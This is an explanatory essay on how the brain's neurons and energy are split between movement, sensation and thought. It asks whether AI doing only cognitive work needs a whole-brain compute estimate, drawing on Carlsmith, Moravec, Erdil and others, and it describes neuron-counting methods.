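# How the brain's neurons and energy are divided between movement, sensation and thought, and what that means for AI compute

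## The parts of the brain and what can be counted in them

The human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, and two folded structures make up most of it. The cerebral cortex is the outer sheet of the large upper brain. The cerebellum, which is more finely folded, sits below it at the back of the head. The cerebellum contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons, the cells that carry and process its signals, but the cortex accounts for most of the brain's mass. *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009) puts the cortex at 82 percent of the total, including the white matter beneath it. The cortex also uses the most energy. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) estimates that it uses about half of the brain's glucose even without that white matter.

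The mismatch matters for forecasting how much hardware a human-level AI would need. Forecasters use several researchers' estimates of how much computation would suffice to do everything a human brain does. These estimates cover the whole brain, including whatever computation it uses for walking, balance and control of the hands. Much of the work that people give to AI systems is cognitive, meaning that a person or a machine can do it through a computer, without moving a body. Neurologists long regarded the cerebellum as an organ of movement. If they were right, a system that only writes software or proves theorems could do without most of the brain's computation if neurons are the proper unit, whereas leaving out the cerebellum changes little if the proper unit is energy.

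### The main divisions

Brain tissue is either grey matter or white matter. Grey matter contains the bodies of neurons, their short branches and most of the connections between them. White matter consists mainly of long insulated fibres that link distant regions. The cerebral cortex proper is a sheet of grey matter a few millimetres thick. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) puts its surface area at about 2,000 square centimetres. Many counts of the cortex's mass include the white matter underneath, which makes a large difference because, by Hofman's figures, cortical grey matter fills about half of the human brain's volume and white matter about another third. Neurologists traditionally credited the cortex with perception, voluntary movement and thought.

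The cerebellum has about a tenth of the brain's mass and was traditionally thought to coordinate movement. The evidence for this role is visible in people with cerebellar damage, who stumble, slur their speech and control their eyes poorly. In *Small but Mighty*, Fiez and Stoodley (2024) recount that neurologists had described these signs by the 1930s, but hold that the cerebellum also contributes to language and thought.

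The remaining parts of the brain are mostly in its core. In the traditional account, the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, maintains breathing and heartbeat; the thalamus relays signals from the senses to the cortex; and the basal ganglia, clusters of neurons deep in the upper brain, help to select and start movements. People who count neurons usually group these structures together as "rest of brain". This group has less than 1 percent of the brain's neurons and about 8 percent of its mass, according to BioNumbers' *Distribution of neurons in adult brain*, an entry in a database of biological quantities. A structure with few neurons can still be essential, as the brainstem is for survival.

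### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and a long fibre called the axon that carries signals away. The axon splits into terminals, and each terminal meets another cell at a synapse, usually across a very thin gap. Carlsmith (2020) gives the standard account of how a signal passes in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. Pumps in the neuron's membrane maintain a voltage across it. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down the axon. At the terminals, the spike lets in calcium, which can trigger the release of a chemical messenger. The messenger crosses the gap and opens channels in the receiving neuron, which raises or lowers that neuron's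 voltage and makes it more or less likely to spike.

The weight of a synapse is the expected size of that effect. Weights change with past activity on both sides of the gap, and neuroscientists consider these changes a main basis of learning. Artificial neural networks also have weights, which are numbers that the training procedure adjusts.

Neurons differ greatly in size and in the number of synapses they receive, and the cerebellum contains both extremes. Its granule cells are tiny and receive only a handful of inputs each. They send excitatory signals to Purkinje cells, which are large and receive a very large number of inputs. *Cerebellar development after preterm birth* describes Purkinje cells as the sole output of the cerebellar cortex, the folded grey sheet on the outside of the cerebellum. Nearly all the neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells. *Beyond synaptic plasticity*,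 which summarises a model of the cerebellum's part in locomotion, uses a ratio of a thousand granule cells to each Purkinje cell. At that ratio, granule cells make up about 97.5 percent of the cells of the main cerebellar types. The cerebellum therefore has the most neurons of any part of the brain almost entirely because of its granule cells.

### Sensory, motor and association cortex

Neuroscientists label a region of cortex by what a person or animal is sensing or doing when it is active, and by what goes wrong when it is damaged. They use electrodes to record which events, such as a flash of light or a touch on one finger, set off spikes in a region. They stimulate a region with electric current or magnetic pulses and watch for a twitch, or ask what the person felt. They examine people and animals with damage to the region. They also scan healthy volunteers doing a task, using either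 functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, or positron emission tomography (PET), which can track the uptake of a radioactive sugar. Anatomists add evidence about wiring by tracing axons from one region to the next.

The results are clearest for the primary areas, which are the first parts of the cortex to receive the signals of each sense or, for movement, the main source of commands to the muscles. Further along, whether to label an area sensory or motor becomes a matter of judgement. The cortex maps each sense several times, and Hofman gives about a dozen maps for vision and half a dozen each for hearing and touch. Early maps follow the layout of the eye's view or the body's surface fairly simply, while later ones represent more abstract properties instead of that layout. Association cortex is whatever is labelled neither sensory nor motor, so its size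 depends on how many of the later maps one chooses to call sensory.

All these methods can mislead. Recordings and scans pick up activity that accompanies a task, whether or not the task depends on it. Many "whole-brain" scans do not fully cover the cerebellum, and Fiez and Stoodley complain that when scans do cover it, researchers demand stronger evidence to call activity cognitive there than in the cortex. Damage is better evidence of what a task needs, but it does not always show where in the brain a function is located. *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Karl Lashley spent decades removing pieces of rat cortex to find where a learned memory was stored, and found that performance fell with the amount of tissue he removed, regardless of where he removed it.

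The word "motor" also covers the preparation of actions. *Neuroscience of Behavior* describes activity in the motor cortex that prepares an action without contracting any muscles. A machine without limbs doesn't need commands to muscles, but it may still need to plan, and the label "motor" doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Five ways to state a region's share

A region's share of the brain can mean its share of the neurons, synapses, energy, mass or surface area. Using any of these to estimate its share of the computation requires an assumption about how the two are related.

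Neurons are what people usually count. Biologists widely treat their number as a determinant of what a brain can do, and some comparisons between species support this view. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, contrasts the capuchin monkey with the capybara, a giant rodent. The monkey's brain is lighter, at 52 grams against 75, but it has more than twice as many neurons, and the monkey's behaviour is far more varied. But Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in the African elephant's brain, three times the human number, with 97.5 percent of them in the cerebellum. If every neuron does the same amount of computation, an elephant's brain computes three times as much as a person's. It is also doubtful that neurons are equal units, because their energy use varies widely. *Function and energy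 consumption constrain neuronal biophysics in a canonical computation* estimates that a granule cell uses about 0.12 billion molecules of ATP, the fuel of cells, each second to handle its inputs, while the larger Purkinje and Golgi cells of the cerebellum use up to about 3.7 billion, some thirty times as much.

Counting synapses gives more weight to neurons with more inputs. The synapse count is also the quantity closest to the usual compute estimates, most of which assign some number of operations to each spike that arrives at a synapse. But the count ignores how often synapses carry spikes, which may differ greatly between regions. It also leaves out any processing that dendrites do on their inputs. Werbos and Wack point to evidence that single branches of human dendrites can produce their own electrical responses, so one human neuron might do work that would take several neurons in another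 species.

Energy use has the advantage of following activity. According to figures collected in *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025), signalling takes about 70 percent of the energy used in grey matter and 18 percent in white matter. The rest goes to maintaining resting voltages and to cellular housekeeping. Grey matter that uses more energy is therefore, roughly, signalling more. But effortful thinking raises the brain's energy use only about 5 percent above its resting level, so total consumption is a poor guide to how much of the signalling serves the current task.

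A unit of energy also doesn't support the same amount of computation everywhere. In computer chips, adding two numbers may take 20 femtojoules and fetching them from memory about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much, according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. Brains also use a lot of energy to move signals, and a region with long or thick axons can use more energy than its neighbour for the same processing. Measurements of energy use sometimes disagree. PET studies show the cerebellum using less glucose than the cortex, while *Oxygen extraction fraction is not uniform in human brain* reports that it uses more oxygen than cortical regions do. The suggested explanation is that the glucose tracer behaves differently in cerebellar tissue.

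Mass is the easiest quantity to measure but probably the worst guide. The cortex makes up 42 percent of brain mass in mice and 82 percent in humans, but across the 18 species that Herculano-Houzel compared, its share of brain mass did not correlate with its share of neurons. Mass also includes white matter, which makes up a third of the human brain and mostly carries signals from place to place.

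Surface area is useful only for comparing regions within the cortex, which is a single sheet that researchers can divide on a map. The thalamus and basal ganglia are not sheets, so shares of surface area cannot be extended to the whole brain. Using area to measure computation also assumes that every square centimetre of cortex holds about the same circuitry. Hofman reports that the number of neurons under a given area of cortex varies in primates, which is evidence against this assumption.

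### What a compute estimate claims

The usual unit for the speed of AI hardware is the floating-point operation per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, which the computer stores as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation.

A whole-brain estimate is a number of FLOP/s that would be enough to perform every task the human brain can perform. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, given the right software. He compares the estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether you have enough to build another. That many bricks would be enough, but fewer might be too. The number is also not the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s. That term has no clear meaning until someone explains what the comparison is for, just as a steel bridge has no obvious equivalent in bricks. The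 estimate also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy.

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* raises the objection that it may be wrong to measure a nervous system's speed in FLOP/s. This objection weakens claims that a brain is equivalent to a certain number of FLOP/s, but it has less force against estimates of how many would be enough to match what the brain can do. Carlsmith assumes only that a computer with enough FLOP/s could perform the same tasks, not that neurons do anything like floating-point arithmetic.

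The parts of the brain enter these estimates in two ways. The method Carlsmith calls mechanistic multiplies the number of synapses by the average spike rate and by the operations each arriving spike requires, so leaving out a region removes its synapses and spikes from the product. His functional method starts with the compute needed to do the job of a piece of the nervous system that machines can already replicate, and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, estimated a billion calculations per second for the retina, the light-sensitive tissue of the eye, and multiplied by about 100,000 to reach 10^14 for the whole brain. The multiplier depends on the size of the piece relative to the brain, which can be quite different when measured by neurons, mass or energy.

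All of this concerns running a finished AI system, not training one. In training, a developer adjusts the system's weights over a very large number of examples. Training compute is a one-off total, so its natural unit is FLOP rather than FLOP per second. Training can take far more compute than a single run. In a 2018 example that Carlsmith cites, the image classifier ResNet-152 used about 10^10 operations to classify one picture, while training it had taken about 10^19, a billion times as many. If an AI could leave out part of what the brain does, running it would take less compute. Training would also take less, to the extent that each run did, because it consists largely of running the system repeatedly.

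Carlsmith's example tasks are writing code from a description of a problem, reviewing a scientific paper and solving competition mathematics, all of which are cognitive work. A person doing them also sits upright, moves their eyes across the page and types, and a whole-brain estimate includes the computation for those actions too. Which of these shares can be subtracted for an AI that does the cognitive work but moves nothing?

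## Three answers to whether a thinking machine needs the whole brain's compute

Researchers have answered this question in three ways. Some think a machine doing only cognitive work could omit much of what the brain computes. Others would keep the whole-brain estimate, because every large part of the brain is necessary for something and leaving one out would save little compute. Still others think the brain's division of resources is a poor guide to machines, which may do the same task differently. These answers conflict less than they seem to, and some people have given more than one.

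### Leaving out what serves the senses and movement

The idea that thinking occupies little of the brain is about as old as AI research. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity at the time ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, and Turing favored the lower values. He believed that higher thinking used "only a very small fraction" of this capacity and that visual memories probably filled most of it. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 digits to play the game well, at least against a blind man, presumably because it would not have to discuss how things look. That is a tenth of the lowest estimate for the brain and a millionth of the highest.

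Turing's estimate was a guess about storage, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views on thinking machines. He thought the machines of 1950 were probably already fast enough, because their components worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. His 10^9 digits now looks low, since even small language models have several billion weights, which take up more bits than that. But the brain's capacity is probably near the top of the range he gave. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) puts it at about 100 terabytes, or 8 × 10^14 bits, allowing one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. A language model that can hold a conversation may take up less than a thousandth of that, so Turing's belief that thinking needs only a small fraction of the brain's storage has held up better than his figure of 10^9.

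Turing also thought a machine could learn without a body. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education needs only some form of two-way communication between teacher and pupil, so the machine's lack of legs or eyes mattered little. Her case is weaker evidence for a machine with no body at all, because she could touch and move, and learned language through her hands.

Moravec gave the idea an evolutionary basis in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, in a passage that Arvind Narayanan reproduces in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Moravec wrote that the large sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of the world and how to survive in it. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", a trick perhaps less than 100,000 years old that seems hard only because people have not yet mastered it. He used this to explain what AI researchers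 now call Moravec's paradox, that computers do well at things people find hard, such as intelligence tests and checkers, but badly at things a one-year-old can do, such as seeing and moving about.

In his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, Moravec roughly estimated that an average computer was a million times as powerful as a person at arithmetic. A new machine had recently calculated pi to more than a billion decimal places, while William Shanks, who held the record for unaided calculation, had spent several years reaching 707 places and had made a mistake at around the 527th. Moravec rated computers and people about equal in narrow kinds of rational thought, such as playing chess or proving theorems, but he rated computers a million times less capable in perception, movement and common sense.

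Moravec later recommended leaving out the rest of the brain entirely, at least for calculation. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he compared procedural thought to ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which people can make only imperfectly, by calming the water through intense concentration. He thought it much easier to "discard the pesky abyss altogether" and make the ripples in a shallow pan, as people do when they calculate with an abacus.

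The cerebellum is the obvious candidate for leaving out of a compute estimate, though neither Turing nor Moravec proposed subtracting a particular structure. Carlsmith credits Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of the AI company Anthropic, with raising the question of whether the cerebellum could be left out for certain types of task. Carlsmith does not attribute an answer to Amodei, and warns readers not to take the report as representing Amodei's views.

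Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimates how many AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence might exist by 2050. He calls the cerebellum "largely irrelevant to mindedness", by which he means having such traits, and notes that people born with only one cerebral hemisphere can function normally. He thinks a person could plausibly get along with a fairly small number of well-chosen neurons, with some loss of coordination, perception and regulation of the body. Leaving out the other neurons might reduce the compute estimate from 10^15 FLOP/s to 10^14 or 10^13.

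The case for leaving parts out can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Large parts of the brain mainly serve perception, movement and the upkeep of the body.
2. Cognitive work makes little use of those parts, since people who lack some of them can still reason and converse.
3. The compute that would suffice for a set of abilities is roughly proportional to the part of the brain that provides them.
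4. An AI that does only cognitive work needs none of the other abilities.

Conclusion: such an AI needs much less compute than a whole-brain estimate.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that cognitive work makes little use of the sensory and motor regions, and some of Moravec's own writing counts against that claim. In the same passage of *Mind Children*, he wrote that reasoning is effective only because older, unconscious sensorimotor knowledge supports it. If that is right, a machine without the regions that hold this knowledge might be able to do sums and little else. In *The Universal Robot*, he also grouped common sense and "intuitive and visual problem solving" with perception and movement, as areas where computers were a million times worse than people. Much cognitive work, such as judging whether a plan is practical or whether software does what its users want, depends on common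 sense.

Moravec also used the whole brain when he forecast hardware, scaling up from his estimate for the retina. Moravec (1998) recalls that *Mind Children* had predicted "humanlike performance" from ten-thousand-dollar personal computers in forty years, and humanlike performance includes seeing and moving. A related essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, estimates that the personal computers of 1999 were a million times less powerful than a human brain, but allows that robots could be useful with less than human-scale computing power. So one can consistently think that a complete human substitute needs the whole brain's compute and that a machine for a limited job needs less.

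### Keeping the whole-brain estimate

In a short passage of his report headed "Do we need the whole brain?", Carlsmith concedes that some tasks do not require all of it. People with parts of their brains missing can still do many things, and some of the few people who have no cerebellum reportedly show little or no loss of intelligence. But he is sceptical that this would justify cutting the estimate by 80 percent, the cerebellum's share of the neurons.

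One reason is that the cerebellum's share is much smaller by other measures. It has about 10 percent of the brain's volume and mass, uses less than 10 percent of its energy and perhaps also has a small share of its synapses. The synapses matter most here because many compute estimates are based on them. He inferred the energy share himself from the cerebellum's weight and a 2012 study that found that the cerebellar cortex uses less energy per gram than the cerebral cortex. He says only "maybe" about the synapses, because his reasoning is based on how few each granule cell has.

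He puts more weight on the purpose of the estimate, which is to cover the full range of tasks a brain can perform. Some of these very plausibly depend on the cerebellum. He tentatively suggests neurosurgery and calligraphy, and notes that people without a cerebellum generally have impairments. He applies the same reasoning to other losses, such as the removal of a hemisphere or the death of neurons in disease. Patients may do well on some tasks, but he expects that one could construct others that require most of the brain.

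He adds that it would be very surprising, given how evolution works, if large parts of the brain that consume a lot of resources were strictly unnecessary. And the possible reductions are unlikely to make a tenfold difference anyway. In his terms, the argument is:

1. A whole-brain estimate has to be enough for every task that the human brain can perform.
2. Some of those tasks depend on the cerebellum, and some probably depend on most of the brain.
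3. Natural selection would be unlikely to preserve large, costly parts of the brain that did nothing necessary.
4. Leaving out the parts that some tasks can do without would probably reduce the estimate less than tenfold.

Conclusion: the whole-brain estimate should stand.

This is a strong argument about every task but a much weaker one about cognitive work alone, and Carlsmith does not apply it to cognitive work alone. He expects that many tasks do not need the whole brain, perhaps including some that matter to AI developers, such as language processing, scientific reasoning and modelling other people. The evolutionary premise doesn't show that cognitive work needs the whole brain either, because natural selection would preserve an organ that people needed for running, throwing and making tools even if it contributed nothing to proving theorems.

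The tenfold limit depends on how many neurons are left out. If compute is proportional to the number of neurons, leaving out the cerebellum reduces it fivefold, because only a fifth of the brain's neurons remain. Leaving out half of those as well makes the reduction tenfold. Shiller's larger discount assumes that much of the cerebral cortex can be left out too. A fivefold reduction is small compared with Carlsmith's plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which spans a factor of ten thousand. It would still matter in practice, because anyone running AI systems could run five copies on hardware that would otherwise run one.

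In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, gave a more general reason to think that a machine could not do everything a brain does with much less compute. Carlsmith asked whether a machine would need fewer FLOP/s if it could perform the brain's tasks by any method, without having to resemble the brain. Christiano expected no material difference. He argued that, across a broad enough range of tasks and inputs, the brain probably performs at least one task with a nearly optimal method while using a substantial part of its resources. By nearly optimal he meant within a factor of ten or a hundred of the most efficient method possible. A machine that had to match the brain on that task could not reduce compute by much more than that factor.

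Christiano offered two comparisons from computer science. Although the computers of the 1960s were primitive, many of their programs, such as those for sorting a list, were probably close to the best possible. His other example is deciding whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be true. The crude method tries all 2^n combinations. Better methods are enormously faster on many formulas, but computer scientists broadly agree that on some formulas no method does much better than the crude one. Christiano thinks most methods do reasonably well on some set of inputs. The brain performs so many tasks on so many inputs that at least one of its methods is likely to be near the optimum for some of them.

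This argument requires only one such task, and Christiano doesn't say whether it would be a cognitive task or something like running over broken ground while watching a ball. An AI that moves nothing would never have to do the second kind. His margin of ten to a hundred times is also wider than the fivefold reduction at issue for the cerebellum. The argument therefore gives a rough lower limit for a machine that does everything the brain does, but it doesn't rule out that a machine that does less could need less compute.

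Forecasters continued to use the whole-brain figure in 2025 and 2026. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, explores how AI automation might change the world economy. It sets a minimum amount of compute for running each task that people do for pay. Epoch AI bases the figure for the easiest tasks, 10^15 FLOP per year, on software that recognises printed characters. For the hardest tasks, it starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP per year, and raises this to 10^24 FLOP per year because it considers the brain highly efficient. That is about 3 × 10^16 FLOP per second, which Epoch AI says could be a hundred times too high or too low.

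The choice directly affects how many "digital workers" the model estimates are available for a task, because the model divides the compute assigned to that task by the compute needed to run one worker on it. Epoch AI's default for the compute available to run AI systems at the start of 2025 is 10^28 FLOP per year, enough for at most ten thousand workers on the hardest tasks. If those tasks needed a tenth as much compute, the same hardware would support up to a hundred thousand.

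A whole-brain figure suits *GATE* because the model ends with the automation of all economically relevant tasks, including manual ones. But the model doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, a simplification that Epoch AI acknowledges. If manual tasks such as surgery or plumbing account for the high compute requirements at the upper end of the scale, the figure may be too high for research or management. Epoch AI doesn't discuss whether some of the brain could be left out, so its use of the figure shows that the convention persists but isn't further evidence that the figure is right for cognitive work.

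Shiller also starts from Carlsmith's benchmark of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human mind, then proposes reducing it. In one of his illustrations, the systems that run digital minds perform 10^24 FLOP/s in 2045, which is enough for a billion minds at 10^15 each or a hundred billion at 10^13. Deciding which parts of the brain to count can therefore change the estimated number of minds a hundredfold.

### Treating the brain's shares as a poor guide to machines

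The share of the brain that serves movement need not resemble the share of a machine's compute that would. Carlsmith's comparison with an old brick bridge also applies to the bridge's parts. Even if a fifth of the old bridge's bricks are in its parapet, a new bridge could have a wire railing, which needs no bricks.

Carlsmith lists several constraints that shaped the brain's evolution but matter less to engineers. A brain has to fit in a skull, run on the energy in food, grow and repair itself, and develop from a limited genome. Its components are slow and unreliable, and evolution cannot redesign it from scratch. Much of what the brain does might therefore be comparatively easy for computers if researchers understood the principles behind it.

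Carlsmith also shows that counting a device's parts can give a badly wrong estimate of its compute when nobody knows how it works. Nvidia's V100, a graphics processor sold for AI, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Assuming one operation per transistor per tick would give 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip performs about 10^14, which is 200,000 times less. Programmers have also simulated an old microprocessor, the 6502, transistor by transistor. Their computer's clock was about a thousand times faster than the original chip's, but the simulation ran a thousand times slower than the chip. Counting synapses could similarly overstate the compute a machine needs. Carlsmith notes that it could also give too low a figure, if a model at that level of detail would fail to reproduce what the brain can do.

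An error that affected every region equally would not change their shares, though. The shares are misleading only if the brain comes closer to the best possible method for some tasks than for others, and Erdil gives a reason to think it does. He estimates that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 FLOP/s, and notes that the leading AI systems of 2024 used at least as much compute as the brain and far more data. If the brain's algorithms were no better than theirs, those systems would already have been superhuman. So the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks, but not for all, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately.

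Erdil expects the brain's best algorithms to be for skills that natural selection has had a long time to improve, and where improvement greatly helped survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Human abstract reasoning is too recent. Communication is old, but he thinks it was under little selection pressure before human culture, because being good at it brings few benefits when everyone else is bad at it. He therefore expected AI to take over much of mathematics and software engineering before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

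He also explains why this ordering seems backwards to most people. Heavy selection leaves little variation between individuals, and people tend to call a task easy when everyone does it about equally well. Walking looks easy because nearly everyone can do it, while mathematics looks hard because mathematicians may differ tenfold in how much they achieve.

Erdil discusses which tasks AI will automate first and draws no conclusion about the compute needed to run them, but one can extend his argument to compute. If the brain's methods for reasoning are poor, a machine with better ones could reason with less compute than the brain uses. If the brain's methods for movement are excellent, a machine might need far more compute than the brain to move equally well, or might fail however much it had. The brain's division of resources would then overstate the share of compute a machine needs for reasoning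 and understate the share it needs for movement.

The argument has weak points, some of which Erdil raises himself. It assumes that natural selection kept finding improvements. If selection reached the best design for movement early on, the additional hundreds of millions of years made no difference. He also stresses that the genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify 100 trillion synapses, so evolution can only have shaped general features such as the brain's architecture, its way of learning and some basic instincts. Moravec made the same observation about the genome in *Mind Children*. His "billion years of experience" therefore cannot be stored in the individual connections of the motor regions, most of which must form through learning during a person's life.

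Narayanan rejects the underlying paradox. He argues that testing it would require measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then checking whether the two are inversely related. Nobody has done this. AI researchers concentrate on tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as playing soccer, or hard for people and easy for AI, such as searching the web. They pay less attention to tasks that are easy for both, like tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, like predicting stock prices. Ignoring those tasks makes difficulty for people and difficulty for AI look inversely related even if they aren't.

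He also finds the evolutionary explanation highly dubious. Reasoning may be new, but it builds on what animal brains have done for hundreds of millions of years, and there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a system could learn without that foundation. As for prediction, people once cited computer vision as an example of the paradox. Then, in about 2012, AI systems became far better at recognising objects, using methods researchers had largely worked out by the 1980s and graphics processors that were new to the field.

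The point about selecting tasks is sound, but it shows only that the paradox is untested, not that it is false. The history of vision is evidence for both sides. Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but matched people at outlining the objects in a photograph only in the 2010s, which is the order he would expect. But machines did match people at a skill that is old and heavily shaped by natural selection, and they did so fairly suddenly, so a skill's age is a poor predictor of when machines will match it or how much compute they will need.

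Narayanan's doubt that reasoning is a separate skill matters more for compute. If reasoning cannot be separated from perception and movement, nobody can assign it a share of the brain or calculate that share by subtracting the others. This doubt also counts against Turing's and Moravec's idea of a small thinking part that engineers could build on its own.

The case for disregarding the brain's shares combines points from several people, none of whom states it in full:

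1. The resources that the brain devotes to a task show at most what is enough for it, and a machine may need less.
2. The brain is probably closer to the best possible method for some tasks than for others.
3. Machines differ from brains in their components, their algorithms and the data from which they learn.

The share of the brain used for a task is a poor guide to the share of a machine's compute that the task would need.

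Shiller reaches a similar view after presenting his brain-based estimates. He writes that future AI systems are unlikely to follow biological models, so it makes more sense to look at existing AI models to see what a digital mind would require. Erdil still considers comparisons with the brain useful, especially for tasks that AI cannot yet do at all, where they may be the only evidence available.

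### Where the answers conflict

People who would leave parts of the brain out and people who would keep the whole-brain estimate are partly answering different questions. Turing asked about typed conversation and Shiller about having certain mental traits, whereas Carlsmith asked about everything a brain can do. 10^15 FLOP/s could easily be enough for every human task while a tenth of that is enough for all the cognitive ones. The two sides disagree about how much less compute cognitive work needs and whether we can learn this from the brain, which depends on a few matters of fact.

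The choice of what to count makes the largest difference for the cerebellum. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that the cerebellum would take even more compute to simulate than the cortex because its connections are sparser. Graphics processors work on full grids of numbers, so they also perform operations for connections that a sparse network lacks. The commenter estimates that a grid for the cortex's 10^14 synapses would need 10^15 entries, most of them zero. Omitting the cerebellum might therefore greatly reduce the compute needed to simulate a brain on such hardware, but it would make no difference to an engineer who never copied the brain's wiring.

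If synapses or energy are the right unit, any large reduction in compute has to come from the cerebral cortex. The size of that reduction depends on how much of the cortex is sensory or motor, and on whether cognitive work can do without those areas. An AI that receives text as data doesn't need to find letters in an image, but it may still need something like what the visual areas contribute when a person pictures a diagram or mentally rotates a shape.

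Whether the cerebellum takes part in thinking matters most for estimates based on neuron counts, because leaving it out accounts for most of the reduction in compute. Reports of normal intelligence in people without a cerebellum would support leaving it out, but Carlsmith notes that other researchers dispute these reports and that some of these people have severe cognitive impairments. Even if the cerebellum contributes to thought, a machine might be able to do the same work in another way with less compute.

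Existing AI systems offer a more direct test. If one does a broad range of cognitive work on far less than 10^15 FLOP/s, then that work doesn't require 10^15 FLOP/s, regardless of what each brain region does. A system that uses more is only weak evidence that more is needed, because its software may be inefficient. Robots could test the claim that movement takes a lot of compute, but only once they move as well as people do. Until then, a robot that runs on little compute may just be doing an easier job.

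## How the neurons were counted and where they lie

The fivefold reduction from leaving out the cerebellum depends on a count of the brain's neurons, and nobody had made one for the whole human brain until 2009. Textbooks gave 100 billion, usually without a reference. When Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent informally surveyed senior neuroscientists in 2007, most believed the number was known, but none could name an original source. Earlier figures ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981 (Alain Goriely, *Eighty-six billion and counting*, 2025).

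In 1988 Williams and Herrup added up anatomists' counts of separate parts of the brain and arrived at about 85 billion neurons, 70 billion of them in the cerebellum. Herculano-Houzel calls this a reasonable approximation, and it is close to her own later result.

### Counting in slices

Most of those partial counts came from thin sections of tissue. Stereology, the modern form of this method, estimates a total from a small sample. An anatomist preserves the tissue, slices it, stains the cells and counts those inside small boxes placed at regular intervals. The anatomist then estimates the total by multiplying the density of cells in the boxes by the volume of the whole structure, or by dividing the count by the fraction of the tissue that the boxes cover.

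In *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014) give figures for four Danish brains that they counted in the second way. In one brain they examined one section in 200, and in each of those sections a fifty-thousandth of the area and 38 percent of the thickness. They counted 325 neurons. Dividing 325 by the product of the three fractions gives 8.6 billion, and doubling this for the two hemispheres gives 17 billion neurons in the cerebrum (the brain without the cerebellum and brainstem).

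The accuracy of an estimate that scales 325 counted cells up to 17 billion depends on how the samples are spaced, because neuron density varies across the brain. In the Danish counts, a cubic centimetre of a man's cortex holds about 37 million neurons in the frontal lobe but 67 million in the occipital lobe, at the back of the head. Multiplying the frontal density by the volume of the whole cortex would give 19 billion neurons, while using the occipital density would give 34 billion for the same brain. Anatomists avoid this error by sampling everywhere, which takes a lot of time in an organ as large as the human brain. If they use volumes, they must also allow for tissue shrinking during preparation.

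Slices also make counting difficult because they show three-dimensional cells in flat sections. Older methods estimated the number of cells from what was visible in a section by assuming that all neurons had a certain shape and size. This assumption was seldom true, and there was no way to correct the resulting error from the data. Walløe and colleagues credit modern stereology with removing this error, so the older counts deserve less trust than those of the last few decades.

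### Counting nuclei in a suspension

The isotropic fractionator, which Herculano-Houzel and Lent introduced in 2005, deals with uneven tissue by dissolving it. The method's only assumption is that every cell in the brain has exactly one nucleus, the compartment that holds its DNA, so counting nuclei amounts to counting cells (Herculano-Houzel, 2014, *The Isotropic Fractionator*).

Researchers soak the brain in paraformaldehyde, which toughens the nuclei. They cut out the regions they want to compare and grind each one in a detergent solution, using a glass tube and a tightly fitting piston. The detergent dissolves the cells' outer membranes but leaves the nuclei whole. When no specks of tissue remain, they rinse the glass several times to collect any nuclei stuck to it. They add DAPI, a dye that makes DNA glow blue under ultraviolet light, top up the liquid to a known volume and keep turning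 the tube over until the nuclei are evenly mixed.

They then place four samples in counting chambers of known depth and count the nuclei in a ten-thousandth of a millilitre of each. Each count should reach at least 50 or 60 nuclei, because smaller counts vary too much by chance. If the four counts differ widely, the researchers mix the suspension again and take new samples.

This gives the number of cells of every kind. To find the share that are neurons, the researchers add an antibody that binds to NeuN, a protein present in the nuclei of most types of neuron but not in other brain cells. A second antibody carries a fluorescent label. The researchers look at no fewer than 500 nuclei and note how many carry the label. The calculation is then:

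Neurons = nuclei per millilitre × millilitres of suspension × share of nuclei with NeuN

In the 2009 count of human brains, the cerebellum had an average of 85.1 billion nuclei. About 81 percent of them carried the neuronal marker NeuN, which gives 69 billion neurons.

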